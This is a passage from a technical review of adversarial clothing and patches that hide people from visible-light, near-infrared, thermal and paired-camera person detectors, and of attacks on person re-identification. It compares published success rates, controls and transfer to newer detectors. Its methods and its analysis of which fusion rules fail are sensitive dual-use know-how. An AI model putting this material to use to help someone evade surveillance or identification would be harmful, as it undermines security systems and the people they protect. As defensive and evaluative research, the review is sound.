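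A board is awkward to carry past a camera, and Thys and colleagues expected that a good simulation of clothing would let the patch work on a T-shirt. Simply printing the same kind of patch on a shirt works badly. Xu and colleagues recomputed the patch on their own footage and printed it on white T-shirts, but it hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18% of frames, compared with 57% for the shirt they designed.

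The 57% average comes from 24 short phone videos, with 928 frames in total, in which two or three people walk and one wears the shirt. The shirt succeeded in 64% of frames indoors, 47% outdoors and 59% with people and places absent from the training footage. Against Faster R-CNN, the corresponding figures were 50%, 42% and 48%.

Xu and colleagues further tested the shirt on YOLOv2 with five wearers. It succeeded in 65% of frames in a parking lot and 54% at a busy crossroads, so other people and clutter did not help the detector much. Posture mattered more. The success rate was 63% for running in place, 53% for crouching and 32% for sitting, which hides part of the print. The shirt worked well up to about 4 m from the camera, and beyond 7 m the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. Huang and colleagues' outdoor camera, by comparison, filmed people 5 to 30 m away.

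Simulation can mislead a designer, as a side experiment by Xu and colleagues shows. A pattern made with a weaker penalty on fine detail succeeded in 82% of simulated frames, compared with 74% for the version they chose. On a real shirt its success rate fell to 51%, because the camera did not capture the sharp detail well.

### Posters, paper dolls and controls

Wu and colleagues ran their tests at about the same time, with more controls. They took 630 photos of printed posters in ten designs at 15 places. One control was the YOLOv2 pattern held upside down, which covers the same area with the same colours. It performed poorly, which suggests that the upright pattern exploits something specific that the detector has learned.

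They also measured how much of the effect comes from covering part of the body, using average precision, which scores a detector's performance over all confidence thresholds out of 100. On edited photos of people, YOLOv2 scored 63.6 without a patch, 48.0 with a plain grey patch and 10.7 with the pattern computed against YOLOv2. Covering part of the body therefore accounts for a little under a third of the drop.

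Wu and colleagues tested the clothing by photographing a person in eight shirts at ten places, from the front and back and at two distances. The sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in about half of the photos. This rate is close to Xu and colleagues' result, although it is based on only about 40 photos per shirt. When the detector did find the wearer, it often drew several broken boxes instead of one.

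The two teams got opposite results from simulating how cloth bends. Xu and colleagues gained 20 percentage points in physical tests. Wu and colleagues used the same mathematical warp, but their patterns performed worse, and they suspect that the extra complexity made the search harder. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues measured the bends on a real moving shirt, whereas Wu and colleagues generated random crumpling.

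To find out why adversarial patterns weaken in the physical world, Wu and colleagues printed photographs of people as paper dolls, laid small paper patches over them and photographed the result. This removed folds and made the patches much easier to position, yet they did only slightly better than the full-size posters. The team concluded that the main cause is the imaging process, which includes pixelation, compression and the camera's own processing. Better fabric simulation cannot recover the effectiveness lost during imaging.

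### Clothes that look ordinary and work from more sides

Later designers tried to fix the strange look of these early shirts and their dependence on a roughly frontal view.

Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, made patches look less strange by choosing them from the realistic pictures an image generator can produce. They tested the method on printed cotton T-shirts filmed with a webcam. They describe the attack performance as competitive, and survey participants found the patches much more natural than earlier ones. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion to Confusion*, replaced the generator with a diffusion model. They claim better-looking patches but only "acceptable" attack performance.

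How much a natural look weakens an adversarial patch depends on the test. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, the naturalistic patch hid people from YOLOv2 in 69% of images, while the patch by Thys and colleagues did so in 53%. Hu, Chu and colleagues found the opposite order in 2023 when they tiled patches of both kinds over whole garments.

*3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) addresses viewing angle, body curvature, wrinkles and partial covering. It reports 86.56% success against YOLOv2 in simulation. In physical tests, the highest success rates were 100% for a wearer who stood still and 77% for one who moved. These maximums are not directly comparable with the 57% average for the T-shirt by Xu and colleagues. The 23-point gap between standing and moving is more informative because both figures come from the same study.

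*Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022) introduced AdvTexture, a pattern that covers the whole garment. Any local piece of the texture is meant to work by itself, so that the pattern still works when the wearer turns. The method trained an image generator and then searched for a pattern that could repeat in every direction. During the search, a sample that ran off one edge of the pattern continued at the opposite edge, so the repeats joined up.

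A repeating texture still bends and disappears behind the wearer's arms, so later teams have built on the three-dimensional garment models of Hu, Chu and colleagues. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports 96.06% physical success against Faster R-CNN for clothes designed to defeat defended versions of the detector as well. Zhou and colleagues extended the pattern to a shirt, trousers and a hat, computing the designs for all three together.

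The most recent camouflage design, *AdvTiles* (2026), builds its pattern from small tiles. The search can change both the tiles and their arrangement, which gives it more freedom than adjusting one large image. *AdvTiles* simulates the camera with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw quickly from any direction. It reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors. It also tests the pattern on real clothes, at various distances and angles.

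### A garment for cameras mounted high up

Most of these designs are made for a camera at roughly the wearer's height. Security cameras usually hang higher, where they capture the top of the head and a shortened view of the torso. Huang and colleagues designed AdvSerial for this higher position and for sequences of frames rather than single images.

The software computed one texture using three kinds of training image. For the first, it pasted the texture as a flat patch onto photographs of pedestrians. For the second, it rendered clothed three-dimensional figures in random poses, from random directions, in front of scenes from roadside cameras. For the third, it rendered the same figures moving through eight consecutive frames. It used the errors from all three to adjust the texture, which covered about 85% of the simulated body.

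The consecutive frames have their own loss. For each frame t, the software computes a value S_t that is close to 1 if the detector's score is well below the threshold and close to 0 if it is well above. The loss is

L_serial = 1 − Σ w_t S_t / Σ w_t

The weight w_t grows with the number of consecutive misses just before frame t. In a simplified version, each frame's weight is 1 plus that number. If the detector finds the wearer only once in an eight-frame clip, the loss is 1/29, or 0.03, when the detection comes in frame 1, and 8/36, or 0.22, when it comes in frame 8, after seven misses. A plain average would give 0.125 in both cases.

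The loss therefore penalizes a detection most when it ends a long run of misses. This suits an attack on software that links detections over time, but is less suited to an alarm that reacts to a single detection, because a detection in the first frame adds almost nothing to the loss. Zhou and colleagues' weighting is better suited to such an alarm because it gives more influence to the frames with the highest scores, wherever they occur.

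Simple tiling leaves visible edges where copies of the texture meet. To deal with these edges, Huang and colleagues' software overlaps neighbouring tiles and cuts a seam where the two look alike and small changes hardly affect the detector. When tiles were joined by appearance alone, the attack no longer worked.

In simulation against YOLOv5n, a small one-stage detector, a version of the method without its new parts succeeded in 82.75% of frames. Adding only the loss for consecutive frames raised this to 85.41%, and the complete method reached 89.85%. These gains are fairly small, but the new loss is not mainly meant to improve success per frame. At a simulated road junction, the longest unbroken run of misses by YOLOv2 was typically about 11 frames and at most about 29. At the 25 frames per second of the team's real camera, those runs would last about 0.4 and 1.2 seconds. Whether such a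 gap matters depends on the tracker, and Huang and colleagues tested several.

### The physical results

For the physical tests, Huang and colleagues printed the garments and filmed them with a Hikvision surveillance camera, mounted 3 m high indoors and 5 m high outdoors. With wearers 5 to 30 m away, the outdoor camera's downward angle to them ranged from about 9.5° to 45°. They counted a frame as a miss if the detector gave the wrong category, or if the confidence or IoU was 0.5 or less.

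The main physical result is a success rate of 74.8% against YOLOv5n, based on 525 images of people in the adversarial clothing, of which 392 scored below the detection threshold. The average confidence fell from 84.30% in ordinary clothes to 39.38% in the adversarial clothing. Scores for the adversarial clothing ranged from 0 to about 0.6, so many were not far below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would allow the detector to find some of these people again, but would also cause more false alarms.

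Huang and colleagues also recorded ten videos, five indoors and five outdoors, with six kinds of movement in each. The table shows the share of cases in which YOLOv5n still detected the wearer. AdvReal, an earlier design by largely the same team, simulates wrinkles and lighting.

| Clothing | Standing | Turning | Swinging arms | Walking | Running | Sneaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
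| Naturalistic patch (2021) | 75% | 79% | 89% | 85% | 83% | 73% |
| AdvTexture (2022) | 8% | 22% | 61% | 53% | 49% | 17% |
| AdvReal | 14% | 23% | 52% | 57% | 42% | 12% |
| AdvSerial | 9% | 18% | 29% | 36% | 16% | 8% |

AdvTexture hid a standing person as well as AdvSerial did, but it failed about half the time when the person walked. AdvSerial did better, but the detector still found a walking wearer in more than a third of cases, and people on surveillance cameras are mostly walking. Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to moving arms, which cover the pattern and expose body parts that it does not protect. Swinging arms could plausibly have this effect, but they do not explain why the detector found runners less often than walkers. With ten videos, chance differences between recordings may be part of the reason.

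Success also depended on the viewing direction. With the wearer 3 m from the camera, the garments made for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 worked from most directions, but their success rate fell close to zero from a few directions behind the wearer. The YOLOv5 garment succeeded more than 80% of the time from the front and sides and less often from some rear angles. In simulation, the same method had kept the success rate at 95% or more from all rear angles.

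In good light, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 mostly scored the wearer below 0.5, and YOLOv5 detected the wearer only occasionally. Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, were still fairly reliable at close range but got worse with distance. Poor light shortened the detectors' range by 2 to 5 m even for people in ordinary clothes.

Two of the team's simulations produced very different success rates for the same method. In one, success was close to 100% for camera angles up to 60°. In the other, which varied the weather at a fixed angle of 60°, the garments succeeded in only 29 to 46% of cases on a sunny day and 54 to 79% on a clear night. On the clear night, the detector also missed 31% of people wearing no adversarial pattern, so darkness accounts for a large part of the apparent success.

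Dela Cruz and colleagues warn against basing strong claims about real-world use on success with one camera or at one distance. Huang and colleagues tested a good range of distances, but with only one camera model. Their tests are still closer to surveillance than phone videos taken at eye level, so the 74.8% deserves more attention than higher figures from simulation.

### What a plain white shirt achieves

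An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the detector misses people in ordinary clothing. Huang and colleagues put plain white, plain grey and random noise on the same simulated clothing. At an IoU of 0.5, YOLOv2 missed 16.95% of the people in white, 13.33% in grey and 14.29% in random noise. Faster R-CNN missed about 6% in each case.

The white garment has no adversarial pattern, so its 16.95% measures how often YOLOv2 misses people in these scenes without an attack. AdvTexture reached 40.00% in the same test, so only about 23 percentage points can be due to its pattern. For AdvSerial, at 89.71%, the difference is about 73 points. Success rates are often reported without such a control, and these may include a similar share of failures that any shirt would have produced.

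The measured success rate also depends heavily on how much overlap (IoU) the testers require for a detection to count. At a required IoU of 0.9, the white shirt used as a control counted as a successful attack on YOLOv2 in 98.86% of cases, because the detector's boxes rarely fit that tightly. At 0.1, its rate was 14.29%. AdvSerial scored 89.71% at every setting from 0.1 to 0.5, so it removed the boxes rather than shifting them.

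The comparison has weaknesses. Huang and colleagues describe 3,696 simulated test images for each pattern, but the percentages they report correspond to whole numbers out of 525. They also used patterns released by earlier teams, most of whom had not computed them for high cameras. The test was designed around AdvSerial's purpose, which gave it an advantage.

### Old patterns on newer detectors

YOLOv2 dates from 2017, and a surveillance operator today is unlikely to choose it. To check whether the published attacks still work on later detectors, Huang and colleagues tested the released patterns, all computed against YOLOv2, on YOLOv8n (2023), YOLOv10n (2024) and YOLOv12n (2025). The table gives the share of people that YOLOv2 missed, followed by the share that the newer detectors found (their recall).

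| Pattern | Missed by YOLOv2 | Found by YOLOv8n | Found by YOLOv10n | Found by YOLOv12n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch by Thys and colleagues (2019) | 52.57% | 92.00% | 96.65% | 95.43% |
| T-shirt by Xu and colleagues (2019) | 50.48% | 95.62% | 92.83% | 97.14% |
| Naturalistic patch (2021) | 69.14% | 98.29% | 96.97% | 98.29% |
| AdvTexture (2022) | 40.00% | 96.95% | 94.64% | 97.14% |
| T-SEA (2023) | 46.29% | 95.43% | 97.62% | 94.67% |
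| TRDPatch (2025) | 64.76% | 94.48% | 97.73% | 95.43% |
| AdvReal | 54.10% | 82.86% | 85.88% | 92.57% |
| AdvSerial | 89.71% | 63.81% | 67.05% | 92.38% |

The patterns from 2019 to 2022 are practically ineffective against newer detectors, each of which found at least 92% of the people wearing them. The patterns may not have caused the few misses, since the test on these detectors had no white shirt for comparison. T-SEA and TRDPatch did no better, although they were designed to transfer to unknown detectors.

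AdvSerial is the exception on two of the three detectors. YOLOv8n missed 36% of its wearers and YOLOv10n missed 33%. These rates would be serious for a security system, but they are far below the 90% against the detector for which the team computed the pattern. YOLOv12n found 92% of the wearers, about as many as with the older patterns. The "n" stands for "nano", the smallest version of each detector. Huang and colleagues note that larger models generally resist these attacks better, so a larger version would probably miss fewer people.

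AdvSerial lowered recall by 19 points more than AdvReal did on both YOLOv8n and YOLOv10n. This does not support Huang and colleagues' suggestion that AdvSerial's advantage is larger on YOLOv10. They reason that, because YOLOv10 works without non-maximum suppression, no other candidate can replace the best one after it fails.

These results cover only old patterns. They don't show how well an old method would work if an attacker with a copy of YOLOv12n used it to compute a new pattern directly against that detector. The table does show that a shirt with a design published in 2019 would give its wearer little protection from a current detector. Zhou and colleagues' clothes transferred better, from YOLOv3 to YOLOv8, but the two studies used different garments, cameras and surrogate models, so the size of the difference is hard to interpret.

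### Why transfer is so uneven

In Huang and colleagues' simulations, too, patterns transferred best between related detectors. The YOLOv5 pattern succeeded in 87% of cases against YOLOv2, while patterns from the YOLO detectors succeeded in only 4 to 30% against Faster R-CNN and 16 to 62% against Deformable DETR. The pattern computed on Deformable DETR reached about 74% against YOLO detectors. An attacker who does not know the target detector might therefore do better by computing the pattern on a transformer, although the evidence comes from a single transformer.

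Another of their results contradicts the low figures for Faster R-CNN. In the comparison with the white shirt, AdvSerial succeeded in 79.24% of cases against Faster R-CNN, supposedly with a pattern computed on YOLOv2. The two results cannot both be correct for the same pattern under the same conditions. The team may have used a pattern made for Faster R-CNN in that comparison. Until someone clears this up, the 79.24% is poor evidence that the pattern transfers from YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN.

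Wu and colleagues found in 2019 that patterns transfer fairly well from YOLO to Faster R-CNN in simulation. Their YOLOv2 pattern reduced the average precision of one version of Faster R-CNN from 82.2 to 21.5, while a plain grey patch reduced it to 50.0. Patterns computed on Faster R-CNN did less damage to the YOLO detectors. But the transfer largely disappeared in physical tests, where both the change of detector and the camera weaken a pattern. The same version of Faster R-CNN was the most robust detector against the posters, and the sweatshirts worked poorly on every detector except YOLOv2.

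Results from printed posters do not always carry over to clothing. FCOS, a detector that Wu and colleagues had never used in training, was the most vulnerable to the posters but quite robust against the shirts. They suggest this is because the shirts look more like the clothing in FCOS's training images. A test with a poster can therefore give a wrong idea of which detectors a garment would defeat.

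Huang and colleagues also tested the patterns on Sparse4D-v3, a detector for self-driving cars that combines several cameras and successive frames. It missed 36% of people without any pattern and 66% with AdvSerial. T-SEA and AdvReal added almost nothing to the 36%, which fits the team's claim that earlier flat designs fail against detectors of this kind, but the 2019 T-shirt pattern reached 65%, almost the same as AdvSerial. This is surprising because the same T-shirt pattern had no visible effect on YOLOv8n. The high failure rate without any pattern suggests that the test was difficult for the detector in any case.

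The eight detectors in Huang and colleagues' main tests all detect a fixed list of object types. Vision-language detectors instead detect whatever a written description specifies, such as "a person in a red coat". The transfer results give little basis for predicting how such a detector would respond to patterns computed on YOLO or Faster R-CNN.

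## Missed detection by infrared and paired cameras

Every pattern in the previous section relies on colour, which is of little use against a camera that records heat. But "infrared" covers two different kinds of camera, and a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

A thermal camera records the heat radiation that objects give off, so a person in front of a cool wall appears as a bright figure even in complete darkness. A near-infrared camera records reflected light, as an ordinary camera does, but at wavelengths people cannot see. Niu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* that many surveillance cameras use one sensor for both visible and near-infrared light. A filter keeps near-infrared light out during the day, and at night the camera removes it and lights the scene with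 near-infrared lamps around the lens.

Printed colour leaves almost no thermal pattern, because red and blue ink on the same shirt soon reach the same temperature and give off heat about equally. In near-infrared light, a colourful shirt tends to look plain and pale, because dyes that look different to people reflect this light almost equally and the sensor's red, green and blue pixels respond to it almost identically. A shirt that hides its wearer by day would therefore probably stop working when the camera switches to night mode.

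### Night cameras with their own lamps

Niu and colleagues exploited this lack of contrast. Clothes normally look plain to a night camera, so a few very bright or very dark areas make a person look unlike anything in the detector's training images. The team divided a simulated body into regions, made each one bright or dark, and used a genetic algorithm to search for the arrangement that most lowered the detector's confidence. The search needed only the detector's scores. Unlike lamps that dazzle a sensor, the clothing carries no light source and relies on the camera's own lamps, which sit next to the lens.

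In physical tests, Niu and colleagues photographed people from all sides at 3, 4 and 5 m. A standard YOLOv5 detector found 98.36% of people without the pattern. The pattern succeeded in 87.93% of cases on average, against 31.52% for an all-bright outfit, so most of the effect came from the pattern's arrangement. Success rose from 76.22% at 3 m to 96.36% at 5 m. The team takes this as a sign that the attack matters for surveillance cameras, which are usually far from the people they film. But the tests stopped at 5 m, so they do not show how far the effect reaches.

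The team also retrained the detector on near-infrared images, which raised the pattern's success rate in simulation from 56.23% to 94.14%. However, random arrangements defeated the retrained detector in 79.80% of cases, and an all-dark outfit did so in 75.94%. The new training images showed only 13 people. The detector seems to have learned to recognize only a narrow range of clothed people at night, so most of the 94% reflects a weakness to any unusual clothing.

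### Patterns of heat

An attack on a thermal detector has to change how warm different parts of the body look. In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) added warm spots with small bulbs fixed to a handheld board. In their videos, the board lowered the average precision of YOLOv3 by 34.48%. A blank board of the same size lowered it by 14.91%, so covering part of the body accounted for more than two fifths of the drop.

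Most later designs instead make parts of the body look colder by insulating them so that less body heat reaches the surface. The attack needs the right pattern of warm and cold areas. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* cites its team's earlier finding that fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect, presumably because a uniformly cooler person still has the outline of a person.

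That earlier work, from 2022, was a garment covered in a pattern like a QR code, and it worked from several angles. It took seven people 15 days to make, and the insulation on the outside looked strange. Other teams used a few simple shapes. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (2023) adjusts the position, angle, length and shade of each block without access to the detector's inner workings. *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024) compares lines, triangles and ellipses, again using only the detector's outputs. In physical tests averaged over several distances, lines succeeded in 61.1% of cases, triangles in 61.2% and ellipses in 96.2%. Ellipses may have done better partly because they can cover more of the body than lines.

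*Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) looks for a single cold patch that works on any pedestrian. It builds the patch from curved blocks because heat images contain smooth, broad structures rather than fine texture. It reports a 92.59% success rate in physical experiments and consistent results on nine detectors in simulation.

### Modelling the body in three dimensions

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* reports the most thorough thermal tests. It adapts the three-dimensional garment models used in visible-light attacks to thermal images. The team photographed people and clothes with a thermal camera and wrapped the pictures around digital models. Clothes look different in thermal images by day and night, indoors and outdoors, so the team made a separate version for each of the four combinations and switched between them at random during the search for an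 attack.

The clothing carries a set of equal insulated squares, and the search can change only where each one sits and how it is turned. That gives three numbers per square. The loss is

L = max s_j + λ L_dist

where s_j is the detector's score for each box that overlaps the wearer sufficiently, and L_dist becomes smaller as the squares move apart, up to a limit. The team added L_dist to stop the squares overlapping, which makes the garment easier to produce, but it also helped the attack. Simulated success was 72.66% without it and 86.38% with it.

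For the physical test, volunteers turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 m from the camera. The team filmed 100 videos and extracted 6,000 images, a third for each kind of clothing. At a confidence threshold of 0.7, YOLOv9 missed the following shares of people.

| Clothing | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Insulated squares in random places | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Insulated squares in computed places | 80.11% | 76.85% |

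The random version is a strong control because it uses the same amount of insulation. Computed placement has a success rate about 54 percentage points higher than random placement. Its success rate stayed above 77% from every direction at 5 m, and between 75% and 78% in sunny, cloudy and foggy weather. After five hours of wear, it fell only from 83% to 78%.

The infrared garment has mostly the same limits as visible patterns. Its success rate dropped quickly beyond 8 m. For people standing, it fell from 81% to 61% when they crossed their arms, because this covered the front of the garment. The pattern also fades on very hot days, when the insulated areas become nearly as warm as the rest of the body.

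The attack transferred poorly to other detectors when the team computed the pattern on YOLOv9 alone. The cloth-and-insulation version of the printed garment fooled YOLOv11 in 42% of cases and DINO, a transformer-based detector, in 19%. The team computed a second garment's pattern on three detectors at once, not including YOLOv11 or DINO, and it fooled those two in 63% and 57% of cases. Newer detectors therefore do not make thermal attacks obsolete, though they seem to have done so for the old printed shirts. However, both thermal garments are also recent.

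### How two cameras become one decision

A paired system points a visible-light camera and a thermal camera at the same scene. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) sorts these systems by the stage at which they combine information from the two cameras. Early fusion merges the two images before detection, mid fusion merges the features that a network extracts from each image, and late fusion merges the predictions. Some systems run two independent detectors and merge nothing.

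With independent detectors, the operator still has to choose what happens when they disagree. An either-sensor rule raises an alarm if at least one detector finds a person. A both-sensors rule raises an alarm only if both do, which reduces false alarms.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the woman in the car park wears a printed shirt that lowers her visible-light score to 0.3, while her thermal score stays at 0.8. The either-sensor rule raises an alarm, but the both-sensors rule misses her even though the print doesn't change her thermal image. A late-fusion system that averages the two scores gets 0.55 and also misses her. She has to fool both detectors in the same frame only under the either-sensor rule.

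### One object, two kinds of physics

Fooling a visible-light detector and an infrared detector at the same time is harder than fooling each in turn with a separate object. The visible pattern depends on reflected light and the thermal pattern on heat, but both have to fit on the same body. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe this as negotiating "two appearance spaces with different physics".

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, looked for a property that both cameras record and chose shape. Their patch is white to the visible camera and cold to the thermal one, and both see the same outline. The attack succeeds only if

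max( f_vis , f_thm ) < threshold

where f_vis and f_thm are the two detectors' scores for the person. This is exactly the condition for evading an either-sensor system.

The search must not evade one camera at the expense of evading the other. For each detector, the team measured progress d as the fall in the score divided by the fall needed to reach the threshold, so d exceeds 1 when the detector misses the person. For example, if the threshold is 0.7 and both detectors start at 0.9, each score must fall by more than 0.2 for its d to exceed 1.

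| Shape | Visible score | Thermal score | Visible d | Thermal d | Sum | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

Shape A has the larger sum, but the thermal detector still finds the person, while shape B evades both detectors. The team therefore ranked shapes by the smaller of the two values. In simulation, the attack success rate against a pair of YOLOv3 detectors was 73.33%, compared with 50.83% when shapes were ranked by the sum. Against two Faster R-CNN detectors, it was 69.17%. Circles, squares and other simple shapes of the same size and in the same place averaged 5.23%, so covering the body does not by itself explain the patch's success.

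The patch cut YOLOv3's average precision by 99.19% in visible images and by 74.31% in thermal images.

In the physical test, both detectors missed a standing person facing the cameras indoors at 4 m in 73.5% of frames. The rate was 46.5% when the viewing angle changed by 30°, 61.5% when the person sat down and 57% outdoors. Each figure comes from roughly 200 frames of a single 20-second recording, so the frames are far from independent trials. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023), which develops a similar idea with a coloured patch, describes earlier cross-sensor patches as effective but their robustness as an open problem.

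Colour would give the attacker more to vary than shape alone, but the colour and heat patterns must share the same surface. Kim, Lee and Ro's flat multispectral patch of 2022 combined the two to attack a mid-fusion person detector. Their 2023 clothing covered a printed fabric with a transparent layer that controls the heat pattern. According to Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, this layer cut the light passing through it by 30% and weakened the print.

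Zhu, Zeng and colleagues avoided the overlap by giving each spot on the garment only one job. In slightly simplified notation, what the two cameras record at spot i is

X_i = p_i · (chosen colour, body heat) + (1 − p_i) · (fixed colour, low heat)

Where p_i is 1, the designer can choose the spot's colour but not its heat, and where p_i is 0, the spot looks cold but its colour is fixed. Every cold spot therefore reduces the area available for the visible pattern. Adjusting all colours and all values of p_i together gave simulated success rates of only 48.2% against the visible detector and 46.4% against the thermal one. The team then alternated at random, fixing the heat pattern and adjusting the colours in some places and doing the reverse elsewhere, which raised the rates to 98.8% and 99.4%.

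### Dual-sensor clothing in front of real cameras

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues filmed five volunteers wearing the clothing indoors and outdoors, from all sides and at distances of 2 to 15 m, with a phone camera and a thermal camera. They took 5,220 pairs of images from 116 videos and used a confidence threshold of 0.6. The table shows how often each system missed the person. The independent detectors are two versions of YOLOv11, one for each camera.

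| Worn or held | Early fusion | Mid fusion | Late fusion | Visible detector | Thermal detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 15.2% | 19.6% | 15.3% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Clothes with a random pattern | 15.6% | 21.5% | 15.3% | 8.8% | 9.7% |
| Unified patch (2023) | 33.4% | 33.3% | 27.6% | 21.0% | 22.2% |
| Adversarial clothes | 73.5% | 76.5% | 79.2% | 61.2% | 64.4% |

The random pattern made no real difference, so the materials alone do not hide anyone. The unified patch did far worse than in its designers' test. Both detectors missed the person in at most 21.0% of cases, even assuming that the thermal and visible misses coincided as often as possible. The test conditions explain part of the gap, since a flat patch cannot work from behind and its designers had tested it on the older YOLOv3, but these conditions are also closer to those of surveillance.

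The team did not build the multispectral patch or the layered clothing because it lacked the special materials. In simulation, the multispectral patch succeeded in 37.2% of cases against the mid-fusion detector, compared with 12.0% for a random pattern. Against the independent detectors, it succeeded in 6.8% of cases in the visible channel and 4.2% in the thermal channel. The layered clothing did slightly worse on most systems. Both designs would therefore rarely defeat a system that reports a person when either sensor detects one.

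### Clothing that switches on

Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, built a garment that looks like an ordinary black T-shirt until the wearer activates it. Heat then reveals a hidden coloured pattern while forming a thermal one. The change takes up to 50 seconds, so the wearer must know in advance where the cameras are.

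The team first searched for a shape that fooled a thermal detector, then kept that shape and searched for colours that fooled a visible-light detector. In simulated tests on four detectors, the pattern succeeded in 80.2 to 88.6% of cases on one set of thermal images, but only 38.4 to 54.4% on one set of visible images. The two sets show different scenes, so the figures do not give a rate for evading both cameras at once.

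Long and colleagues report a success rate above 80% in physical tests in rooms, a lift, a shopping centre and a street. They do not break this figure down by camera or state how often both detectors missed the wearer in the same frame. The figure is also surprisingly high, because physical attacks usually do worse than their simulations and the visible pattern reached at most 54.4% in the team's simulation. The team made garments only from its ten best patterns, which may explain some of the difference. Without a rate for each camera, the 80% is weak evidence about evading a paired system.

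The range tests show more clearly where a second camera helps. The clothing worked within about 35° of the frontal view and up to 30 m away. Beyond 30 m, the coloured pattern became too small and blurred to work, so the visible-light detector began to find the wearer, while the thermal detector still failed. At that distance, a system would raise an alarm if it required a detection from only one sensor, but not if it required both.

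### Whether a second sensor closes the gap

Adding a second sensor restores detection when a pattern is made for only one kind of camera, provided that either sensor can raise the alarm. When clothing is made to fool both sensors, detection depends on how often both detectors miss the same person. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues measured each detector's miss rate separately, but the two rates still give a minimum for how often both fail. If the visible detector misses 61.2% of people and the thermal detector 64.4%, at least 61.2 + 64.4 − 100 = 25.6% must escape both.

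| Rule | The system misses the wearer if | Possible miss rate | Miss rate if the detectors fail independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor raises the alarm | both detectors miss | 25.6–61.2% | 39.4% |
| Both sensors must agree | at least one detector misses | 64.4–100% | 86.2% |

The two patterns are unlikely to work independently, since an awkward pose or a long distance can affect both in the same way. This correlation would raise the either-sensor miss rate above 39.4% and lower the both-sensors miss rate below 86.2%. For people in ordinary clothes, the either-sensor rule would miss at most 9.4%. The second camera may therefore help a great deal against this clothing or hardly at all, but it cannot bring the miss rate back to normal. Wei, Huang and colleagues also directly measured both detectors failing together, though only with one patch under fairly easy conditions.

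Requiring both cameras to detect a person is worse than relying on one, because an attacker can evade the pair by fooling either detector, whether with a thermal garment or a printed shirt. None of these teams tested this rule, but the single-sensor results set a minimum for how often it would fail. The insulated clothing defeated YOLOv9 in roughly four frames out of five, so it would defeat a both-sensors system that used YOLOv9 as its thermal detector at least as often.

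Fusion did not help either. All three fused systems missed wearers of the dual-sensor clothing more often than both independent detectors did. They also missed people in ordinary clothes more often, which accounts for part of the difference. After subtracting those misses, the clothing raises the miss rate by 57 to 64 percentage points for the fused systems and 52 to 53 for the independent detectors. The systems use different underlying detectors, so the remaining gap may have little to do with fusion.

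Independent detectors are not clearly harder than fused systems to fool with patterns computed on another system. In simulation, patterns that Zhu, Zeng and colleagues computed on a fused system fooled an independent pair of YOLOv11 detectors in at most 1% of cases, but an independent pair of Deformable DETR detectors in 49 to 92%. Patterns computed on the YOLOv11 pair fooled the early-fusion system in 61.0% of cases, the mid-fusion system in 86.4% and the late-fusion system in 38.2%. The choice of detector therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice between fused and independent designs. An attacker who does not know the design can also compute one pattern on all the types of system together. Such a pattern succeeded in at least 96% of cases against each of the four systems used to compute it, and in 76 to 99% against four others.

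Fusion creates one weakness that separate detectors lack, because it depends on the two images lining up. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) exploits this by combining a camouflaged patch with a shift in where the target appears in the infrared image. The fused detector then has evidence of a person in both images, but at different positions. Two independent detectors under an either-sensor rule would not need the positions to match, so a shift alone should not stop the alarm.

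## Mistaken identity: attacks on person re-identification

Clothing can also defeat a search across cameras without hiding the wearer. The detector still draws a box around a woman in a car park, but the re-identification software matches the image inside it to the wrong person.

The operator's search image is the query, and the stored images that the software ranks against it form the gallery. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If every embedding has length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2 × similarity, so ranking by smallest distance gives the same order as ranking by greatest similarity.

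Suppose the operator searches with an image of the woman from the parking bays, and the gallery holds three images from other cameras. The table gives each image's similarity to the query and its rank.

| Stored image | Ordinary clothes | Evasion pattern | Impersonation pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman, in the stairwell | 0.84 (1st) | 0.40 (3rd) | 0.48 (3rd) |
| A passer-by | 0.61 (2nd) | 0.58 (1st) | 0.57 (2nd) |
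| The person she imitates | 0.45 (3rd) | 0.47 (2nd) | 0.76 (1st) |

The evasion pattern pushes the true match to the bottom of the list, and the passer-by comes first although his score has barely changed. The impersonation pattern must also move one chosen person to the top. If the operator had set a minimum similarity of 0.65, the search would return nobody after evasion, so the operator would at least know that the search had failed, but after impersonation it would return the wrong person with a high score.

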